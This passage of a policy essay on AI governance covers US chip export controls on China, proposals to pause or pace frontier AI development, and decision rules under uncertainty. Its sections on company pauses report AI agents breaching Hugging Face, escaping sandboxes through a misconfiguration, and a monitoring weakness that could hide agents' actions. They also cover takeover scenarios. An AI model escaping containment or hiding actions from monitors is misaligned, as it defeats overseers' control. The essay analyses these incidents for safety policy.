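| The controls leak too much to matter | 7 months | 7 months | None |
| The controls spur efficiency | 10 months | 7 months | 3 months shorter |

Nobody can observe how far Chinese AI models would lag American ones if China could buy all the chips it wanted. A comparison with the period before the controls would help a little, but Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, when the controls were already in force. Distillation also makes their effect harder to judge. If Chinese developers mostly learn from American models, the lag may depend on how long copying takes, and extra chips might not shorten it much.

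Beijing's own restrictions make the baseline even harder to work out. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have roughly as much computing power as all the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Washington was willing to let Chinese companies have H200s, so the American controls aren't what kept these chips out. But Beijing might have been more willing to depend on Nvidia if the United States had never cut off supplies.

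The November rule could help separate the three explanations, because it should hurt companies that rent many chips abroad more than companies that use chips in China. If the heavy renters fall further behind over the next year or two while the others keep pace, computing power matters and the controls can lengthen the lag. This comparison would be imperfect because the companies differ in other ways and Beijing may help the ones the rule hurts.

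If the Chinese companies that rent computing power don't fall behind, one would need to know whether they had really lost access. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). By mid-February 2027, their applications should therefore show BIS some of what Chinese companies have been renting. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. These records might show whether Chinese companies kept their access through front companies.

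Researchers could test whether scarcity spurs efficiency by comparing how much computation Chinese and American developers need to reach the same benchmark score, and how quickly that amount falls. A faster fall in China after each tightening of the limits would support the idea. Even then, the gap between the two countries might not shrink, because American developers can copy published methods and run them on many more chips. Too few developers currently disclose their training computation for a good comparison.

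### What developers do with a lead

Even if the controls lengthen China's lag, they can make the leading developers more careful only if fear of China is part of why those developers hurry. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so an American developer's closest rival is usually another American developer. If OpenAI is mainly worried about Anthropic, slowing DeepSeek does little to reduce the pressure on OpenAI to hurry.

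The voluntary delays of 2026 don't suggest that developers needed a bigger lead in order to delay. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was much shorter than even a four-month lead. Both that delay and OpenAI's pause came in a year when the gap in hacking ability had narrowed, and after the companies' own models had broken into other organisations. Those break-ins explain the timing better than the lead does. A larger lead might still have allowed longer delays, especially if a company feared that rivals would overtake it.

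Controls could even speed up the leaders. Nvidia still makes the chips it can't sell to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the new rule would not affect the company's total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. Many of those chips will presumably go to American companies. The lead could then grow because the leaders go faster, which would leave less time to find out whether each new model is safe.

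A lead over China may also make safety rules easier to pass at home. Opponents of such rules often argue that they could cause the country to lose to China, and this argument should carry less weight when China is far behind. But officials who see AI as a race may treat a lead as a reason to keep racing.

The case for slowing the spread of dangerous abilities is stronger, because it doesn't depend on American restraint. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without refusing. If the controls delayed such a model by three months, software companies would have three more months to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their products. The benefit is temporary and depends on defenders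 using the time.

### A free win?

Some people who want much stronger AI regulation see chip controls as close to a "free win". The controls slow development in China, and both people worried about AI and people who want America to build it faster support them. Most of the opposition comes from chip makers. Some people fear that the controls will only push China to build a better industry, but these advocates reply that obstacles don't usually help an industry grow.

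That reply is fairly convincing for the next few years. The opposing view had influence in Washington, where officials considered whether H200 sales could slow China's push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The think tank IFP had already argued that the sales would achieve little, because Huawei's real constraint is equipment and Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips anyway. Beijing's treatment of the H200 has since supported the second point. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

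The worry about a separate supply chain is more serious in the long term. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, but Huawei has now overtaken it as the country's main source of AI computing power. If China eventually makes all the chips it needs, the United States will lose a way to slow it down and a way to count its chips. Without that count, an agreement to limit AI would be harder to verify.

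The controls also affect whether there is any agreement to verify. According to SemiAnalysis, China responded to American restrictions by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that resuming Nvidia's sales was necessary to restart those exports. In November 2025, after trade talks, BIS suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by companies on its blacklists (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). A year later China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures to the rule on rented chips, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping.

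The controls might make it harder to negotiate limits on dangerous AI, because a government that expects the other side to use any deal to stay ahead has little reason to accept inspectors in its data centres. In principle, they might also help, because the United States could offer chips in return for such limits. So far it has traded chips for minerals and tariff revenue.

The strongest argument that the controls have drawbacks is that China loses chips while American developers gain them and keep racing one another, and the two governments trust each other less when they need to agree on limits. Nobody has shown that these effects outweigh the benefit of delay, but there is some evidence for each. The broad support for the controls is also less reassuring than it looks, because it includes both people who are worried about AI and hope developers will use the lead to work on safety, and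 people who want faster progress and hope they won't.

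## Pausing or slowing frontier development

A pause on training more capable models seems to suit a government that doesn't know which precautions work, because officials can stop development before choosing a test or standard, while researchers look for one. Somebody still has to decide when to resume, and the pause lowers the risk only if researchers use the time well, other developers also stop or are too far behind to matter, and progress doesn't jump when training resumes.

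Most proposals made in 2026 would slow development rather than stop it, an approach their supporters call pacing. A slowdown depends on much the same assumptions as a pause, though the jump afterwards is smaller.

### The calls to slow down

In 2023 an open letter called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not, according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. No leading developer announced such a pause.

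In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains why he now wants to slow down. He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Since then, AI has begun to do a growing share of AI development, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

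An Anthropic co-founder believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants more time to test models and to study what happens inside them, which is called interpretability.

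In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in *The key bottleneck for effective AI governance*), and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not ask anyone to stop or pause. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague.

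The employees' request is easier to defend than a pause. Tools for checking what developers do would be useful even without a slowdown, and developing them doesn't commit anyone to one. The number of signatures shows that many insiders are worried, but it isn't evidence that slowing down would reduce risk.

Scott Wiener and two other state legislators, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, proposed a quicker route on 4 September. They asked AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework among themselves and let third parties verify it. The three, who had all written AI safety laws, said that the pact should not replace government action, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

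Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all welcomed Amodei's essay, but the two governments that matter most did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The Chinese suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips away from China as well as negotiate with it.

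### One company, one country or everyone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI companies' leaders increasingly agree that AI may need to slow down, but that any company slowing down alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage.

Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for twelve months. If the rival keeps its pace, it draws level after four months and is eight months ahead when the leader starts again. The world's most capable model arrives only four months later than it would have otherwise. If the leader has a lead of *L* months and stops for *P* months, then

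delay to the frontier = the smaller of *L* and *P*.

The last eight months of this pause give the world no extra time and let the rival take the lead. The pause could make a catastrophe more likely if the rival is less careful than the leader, but losing the lead does no harm if the rival is more careful.

A company's closest rival is often only a few months behind, so a company that pauses alone can't give the world much time. But it can still make its own systems safer. The Hugging Face breach came from a test inside OpenAI, and a developer that stops running agents until it has fixed their sandbox removes that danger, whatever its rivals do.

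*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, describes four ways to get more than one company to pause. The mildest relies on public pressure. In the others, developers agree when they will pause, or a single auditor tests all their models and they all pause if any model fails, or the law requires them to pause. The shared auditor would solve much of the problem in the example, because a company whose model failed would not fall behind. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law, and Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

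A country has a longer lead to use up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in early August, proposes ways for the United States to slow down. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese developers learn from American models and use American algorithms, so they would slow down if the Americans stopped producing new ones. The simple example is therefore too pessimistic for a country, though the figure of a year is a guess by people who favour slowing down.

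They also argue that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign state, so if a company races ahead, China might soon steal the same abilities. If developers improved their security during a slowdown, the United States could have a larger lead when it matters most. The government could let companies speed up again if China came close, provided the government noticed in time.

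Amodei nevertheless rejects a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that excludes China, and asks whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. His other two reasons suggest that he would not, and they are his real disagreement with people who want to stop.

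Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the country resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

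The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement between governments could last for years or even decades. Such an agreement would be much harder to check than a domestic rule. An outside expert based at OpenAI can find out what the company is doing, but neither the US nor the Chinese government would rely on such an expert to rule out a secret data centre in the other country. The project suggests physical checks, such as devices attached to a data centre's network cables, which could help inspectors see what its chips are being used for. Governments would need to develop these devices soon and keep track of chips outside the agreement.

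### The jump when training resumes

Chip factories can keep producing chips while developers pause frontier training, so the computation available for training can keep growing. If it grows fivefold a year, the first training run after a one-year pause can be five times the size of the last one before it. After a two-year pause, it can be 25 times the size.

Without the pause, developers would have reached the same size by the end of the first year in smaller steps, perhaps by training four models, each about one and a half times as large as the one before. Each model would have given people a chance to notice a dangerous new ability before it grew much stronger. The pause keeps the world safer for a year, but people then lose those chances to notice a danger early.

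The jump is larger if researchers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. At the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated, the same chips can achieve about 2.8 times as much after a year. Combined with fivefold growth in computation, that makes the jump about 14-fold. The table shows how large the jump could be for the first training run after a one-year pause, measured in computation at the old level of efficiency.

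| | Efficiency research stops | Efficiency research continues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep accumulating | 5 times | About 14 times |
| The stock of chips stays the same | No jump | About 2.8 times |

Controls on hardware therefore make a large difference. If governments froze the stock of chips as well as training, most of the jump would disappear. They could also freeze the chips and let training continue. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 200 times as much effective computation as today's best model used. At the normal growth rate of 14 times a year, developers would get there in about two years, since 14 × 14 is roughly 200. With the number of chips fixed, they would need about five years to get there through efficiency gains alone, and they would still pass through all the smaller steps.

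These figures are only as reliable as the growth rates behind them. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, and engineers might fail at a training run five times larger than anything they had tried. But AI systems that do research could raise efficiency much faster than people did.

Letting companies use the chips to serve customers during a pause doesn't solve the problem either, because the companies can switch the chips back to training the day the pause ends. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and expects a long international agreement to produce more of it than a short domestic slowdown would. The project's plan for such an agreement includes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, because it fears that if the agreement collapsed while the chips still existed, a very fast race would follow.

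### What the rule would forbid

A pause also needs a definition of what has to stop, which is especially hard to write for recursive self-improvement. Lorica asks whether a ban would apply to an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Amodei agrees that there is no natural place to draw the line. Anthropic has used AI models for years to write code that filters its training data, while at the other extreme a model might build its own successor without human involvement.

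He therefore proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. This rule depends on dates rather than on the nature of self-improvement. An inspector would still have to decide whether the new model was significantly more capable, and whether an engineer who used it to fix some software was improving a future model.

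Lifland estimated the rule's effect with his group's forecasting model, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Under those assumptions, the rule would delay AI that could fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians with a wide spread. The group had earlier suggested waiting about nine months.

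Another approach is to regulate what companies do with their chips. The AI Futures Project's simplest version of a pause would make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. An official could check this without any theory about which research is dangerous, and the companies would keep earning money. They could still stockpile training data for use after the pause, and their engineers could make existing models cheaper to run.

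A milder version might reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety research. To discourage this, the project would require them to publish the code and results of work done with the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that cheated would be paying for research that benefits its competitors. The researchers acknowledge that companies might keep their newest methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant.

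On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Perplexity reflects ability more closely than a count of training operations does, so a limit on it would be less likely to miss a small but efficiently trained model. But two models that predict text equally well can behave very differently when they have tools and a goal.

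### Can researchers use the time?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that people learn to align AI by testing their methods on real models, so a pause would deprive them of the feedback they need. She also expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, which would attract researchers and investment while caring less about safety. Finally, she expected hardware accumulated during the pause to speed up progress once it ended.

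Amodei accepts her premise about feedback but draws a different conclusion for 2026. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers could learn a lot during a pause by studying existing models. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a list of work they could do, including much better interpretability, practice in auditing AI companies, investigations of individual incidents, and stronger ways to control models that misbehave.

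Belrose's argument would apply again once researchers had learned most of what they could from today's models. Methods that work on these models might also fail on much more capable ones, just as Amodei thinks lessons from 2023's models would have failed on today's. So the best time to pause is probably shortly before models become too dangerous to study, but nobody knows when that is.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project are confident that aggressive slowing would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their individual median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some of them think slowing now would also clearly help, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. A country that starts early may use up its lead before the most dangerous period, but waiting until everyone agrees it is time to slow may mean starting too late.

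Campaigning for a pause could also backfire. The forum essay *AI pause governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns about campaigns that don't focus on explaining the risk of extinction. Officials who hear only that AI is powerful might pass rules that don't address the danger, or decide that their own country should get it first. Trump's reply to Amodei sounds like the second reaction. But Amodei had described the danger at length, so a clear explanation doesn't guarantee a better response.

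### What the companies' pauses did

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026. None of the three main cases was a complete halt.

| | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold on 18 August |
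| OpenAI, autumn | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security tests in which its own agents tried to escape | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, winter | Pretraining of its next model | Other research and development | At least six weeks, from November to January |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results, often while using tools. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided task by task which ones to resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued throughout.

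OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company had fixed. Before July, it had not monitored all the training and other runs in which models used tools. Once a model is capable enough, the company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also isolated its experiments better from one another and from the internet.

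In September a research model still exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. During the second pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences. They found services that OpenAI had misconfigured and previously unknown flaws in software it used. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says that these weaknesses let agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. It says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

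OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Later that month METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

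These pauses are decent evidence that a developer can find and fix real dangers in a few weeks. OpenAI might have found some of the flaws without stopping, but its agents would meanwhile have kept working behind weak defences. The September pause also supports Belrose's point about feedback, because capable models did the testing. However, security engineers already understand containment fairly well, so a few weeks of repairs are weak evidence about whether a year would be enough to keep a far more capable model from trying to leave its sandbox.

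Competitors did not wait for OpenAI during its second pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused "at a real competitive cost" and often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI hasn't said how large the cost was. Eleven days is too short to show what rivals would do during a year-long pause.

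Anthropic's delay was a precaution. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. OpenAI published its own essay on the same day, 30 November, but did not announce a matching delay in it. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its record stock market debut, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says raised $81 billion, so the company could probably afford to wait.

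Lifland estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining, the first stage of training, postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the next run will benefit. He estimates that the 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over AI research, delaying full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland wants a much longer pause, which may incline him to find short ones inadequate, but a delay that lets research continue seems unlikely to postpone dangerous abilities by anything close to its full length.

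### How a pause ends

The companies decided for themselves when to resume, but a legal pause would need a rule for when to end it. Applying that rule may require the knowledge that officials lacked when they imposed the pause. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The call had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support. Experts disagree so much about AI risk that this could take decades, which many of the signatories would accept.

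Under one of the AI Futures Project's August proposals, independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would let the companies continue only while the estimate stayed below a numerical limit. In the project's example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of takeover. Careful regulation by the United States alone cuts that to around 40%, or roughly 1% per month for each of three companies. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a method that can distinguish a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one. The researchers called this system their best guess at the ideal in August, but by December Lifland was arguing for limits on computing power instead, because of the current state of risk-assessment science.

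An end date would avoid the need for any such measurement, but the pause might then end before the work was done. Officials can also replace a pause with a review procedure, as the United States did with its pause on risky virus research. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, but the agency later made exceptions for ten of them. The number of exceptions suggests that the original definition covered a lot of work that officials wanted to continue.

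The government used the pause to commission a long study of the risks and benefits and get recommendations from an advisory board. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments before paying for them. The pause had applied only to federal money, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue. There was also little danger of a sudden jump in progress when it ended, because a laboratory that waits three years doesn't build up anything like the stock of unused chips that could accumulate during an AI pause. The new procedure did not settle whether the research was worth the risk, and in May 2025 Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous work of this kind.

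## Comparing the measures when probabilities are unknown

A government choosing between a reporting law and a pause would struggle to estimate the expected harm from AI catastrophes under each option, because experts' probabilities can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. It needs those estimates for a cost-benefit analysis, the normal starting point, in which it would add the cost of each measure to the expected harm and pick the option with the lowest total.

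In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, the median was 0.38%. The institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

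Suppose, with invented figures, that a law costs $10 billion and reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage by a tenth. The law is worth $200 billion if the worried group's estimate of that chance is right, but only $1.2 billion if the sceptics' is, in which case most of the money is wasted.

More recent surveys cover smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters both thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harm by 2050. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050. Of those who also said how much risk they would accept, 61% thought the actual risk equaled or exceeded what they would accept.

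Even if everyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe, a legislature choosing between laws would still need to know how much each one would change it. Surveys on particular measures mostly record approval. Jonas Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, asked 51 experts whether leading developers should adopt each of 50 practices, such as accepting outside audits. On average the experts agreed with all 50, which doesn't help someone who has to choose among them, and they did not estimate how far each practice would reduce the risk.

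### Are the estimates worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these figures. A car insurer can calculate the probability of a crash from past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to support such a calculation. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics, but no comparable theory predicts how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves estimates based on personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

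A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore keep an excellent record for life.

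They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a reasonable sceptic does not have to accept a guess as one.

However, they add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented that, given the uncertainty, they can't be confident of that either. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, similarly asks how much they think restrictions would increase the risk. Declining to act also rests on an estimate, because it makes sense only if the danger is small or if the costs or harms of the available measures would exceed the harm they prevent.

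Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments already regulate risks such as climate change and pandemics without knowing their exact probabilities. He also thinks the experts' figures are better supported than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. A forecaster can separately estimate the chance that someone builds AI more capable than people, the chance that it is misaligned, and the chance that humanity doesn't survive it. Past events give some guidance on each estimate, and multiplying the three gives the overall probability.

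This makes the reasoning easier to inspect but doesn't make the answer much more precise. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%, a range about as wide as the disagreement in the 2022 tournament. Tokson also says that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the survey he seems to mean, between 38% and 51% did, depending on the wording of the question.

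So the figures are too weak to settle a policy, but that doesn't mean the risk is negligible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests a way to show how weak they are. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap measures your ignorance, and it shrinks as you see more sides.

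Researchers can also grade the evidence without giving a probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and a model's ability to copy itself. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious flaws, mostly because the experiments were artificial. They say the rating doesn't mean the danger is unlikely. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, a year before the Hugging Face breach. Uuk and colleagues conclude that governments should pay for better evidence and that weak evidence doesn't justify inaction.

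### Three rules and one example

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, notes that they may also disagree about which actions are available or how much the outcomes matter. All of this applies to frontier AI, but decision theorists still have rules for comparing options.

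The following example has three options and three possible futures. The numbers are invented. Each is a loss that includes the harm from AI and the cost of the measure, so lower is better.

| | Developers are too careless | Danger comes mainly from actors beyond the law | There is little danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Reporting and inspection | 80 | 58 | 2 |
| A pause by one country | 40 | 90 | 30 |

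Reporting and inspection help a little if developers are careless and have little downside if they are not. The pause prevents most of the harm from careless developers at home. If the danger comes from abroad, the pause makes things worse by giving less careful rivals the lead, and if there is little danger, it gives up the benefits of AI.

The expected-value rule multiplies each loss by the probability of that future and adds up the results. If nobody knows the probabilities, one can give the three futures equal weight, which makes the expected loss an average of the three losses. Reporting then has the lowest expected loss, at (80 + 58 + 2) ÷ 3, or 46.7, while the pause and no rule both have 53.3.

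A more cautious method is to compare only the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this minimax for losses and maximin for benefits. The worst loss is 100 with no rule, 90 with the pause and 80 with reporting, so reporting is again the best option.

Another rule minimises regret, which is the difference between the loss you suffer and the smallest loss you could have had in that future. If developers are too careless, the pause gives the smallest loss, 40. Someone who chose reporting loses 80, so their regret is 40. The smallest possible losses in the three futures are 40, 58 and 0, which give the following regrets.

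| | Developers are too careless | Danger comes mainly from actors beyond the law | There is little danger | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Reporting and inspection | 40 | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| A pause by one country | 0 | 32 | 30 | 32 |

This rule favours the pause because it heavily penalises reporting for doing so little about careless developers when a much better option was available. The worst-loss rule counts only the size of the final loss, not the missed opportunity.

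No theorem shows that one of these rules is right for every decision. Looking only at the worst loss suits someone who could not survive it, but the rule would reject an option that was slightly worse in one future even if it was far better in all the others. The weakness of regret is that it depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a worldwide agreement to slow down, with losses of 20, 20 and 30. The agreement has the least worst regret, at 30. But the worst regret is now 60 for reporting and 70 for the pause, so reporting ranks ahead of the pause instead of behind it. Listing the agreement therefore affects which of the two looks better, even if it later proves impossible to negotiate.

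### Measures that work across many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called Robust Decision Making. A robust measure does acceptably across many plausible futures, though it may be best in none. The analysts first agree with the decision-makers on goals, options and uncertainties. They then use a computer model to calculate how each option would turn out in thousands of different futures. The model doesn't need to predict which future will happen. The analysts look for the conditions that make each option fail, then redesign the options and test them again.

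Helgeson illustrates the approach with a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs. The goal is at least a 95% chance of meeting all demand for water in any year. The analysts work out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss this goal. Climate scientists then have to judge only whether the region is likely to become too dry, which is much easier than forecasting the climate in detail.

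The same approach works on the AI example. Let *p* be the probability that developers are too careless and *q* the probability that the danger comes mainly from actors beyond the law. The expected losses are

no rule: 100*p* + 60*q*

reporting: 80*p* + 58*q* + 2(1 − *p* − *q*)

pause: 40*p* + 90*q* + 30(1 − *p* − *q*).

Reporting does better than no rule if 11*p* + 2*q* is more than 1, and better than the pause if 17*p* − *q* is less than 7. Both conditions hold whenever *p* is between 10% and 40%, whatever *q* is. So someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that developers are too careless and someone who thinks it is 40% can support the same law without settling their disagreement. In CSET's terms, a government with a belief of 10% and a plausibility of 40% knows enough to choose between these three options.

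The disagreement matters outside that range. When *p* is above about 44%, the pause is better than reporting, whatever *q* is. Having no rule is best only for someone who puts *p* below about 9% and thinks danger from beyond the law is fairly unlikely. Different losses would move these boundaries, but people could still use the calculation to see which disagreements affect the decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a looser version of this test in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the paper's assumptions are wrong.

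But a measure can be harmless in every future and still do too little in the one where people need it most. Reporting alone, for example, leaves a loss of 80 if developers are too careless. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also asked whether policies shouldn't help if the risk turns out to be high. A government that chose measures only because they were harmless would tend to end up with weak ones.

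### The value of finding out

Analysts using Robust Decision Making usually respond to such a weakness by making the measure adaptive. The government takes a first step now, decides which events it will watch for, and plans what it will do if they happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) mentions one such proposal, Holden Karnofsky's "if-then" commitments, under which a developer would shut down a model if it showed dangerous capabilities.

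Suppose that reporting and inspection reveal which of the three futures is real before the government decides what to do next. If developers are too careless, it imposes a pause. The loss is then 50, more than the 40 from an immediate pause, because finding out took time. If the danger lies beyond the law or is small, the government does nothing more, and the losses stay at 58 and 2.

| | Average loss | Worst loss | Worst regret |
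|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 53.3 | 100 | 60 |
| Reporting, and nobody acts on it | 46.7 | 80 | 40 |
| A pause by one country | 53.3 | 90 | 32 |
| Reporting, and the government acts on it | 36.7 | 58 | 10 |

Reporting followed by action ranks first by all three rules, and it still does well if the government often misreads the evidence. If the government did so a quarter of the time, pausing when it shouldn't and failing to pause when it should, the expected losses in the three futures would be 57.5, 66 and 9. The average would be 44.2 and the worst regret 17.5, well below the pause's 32.

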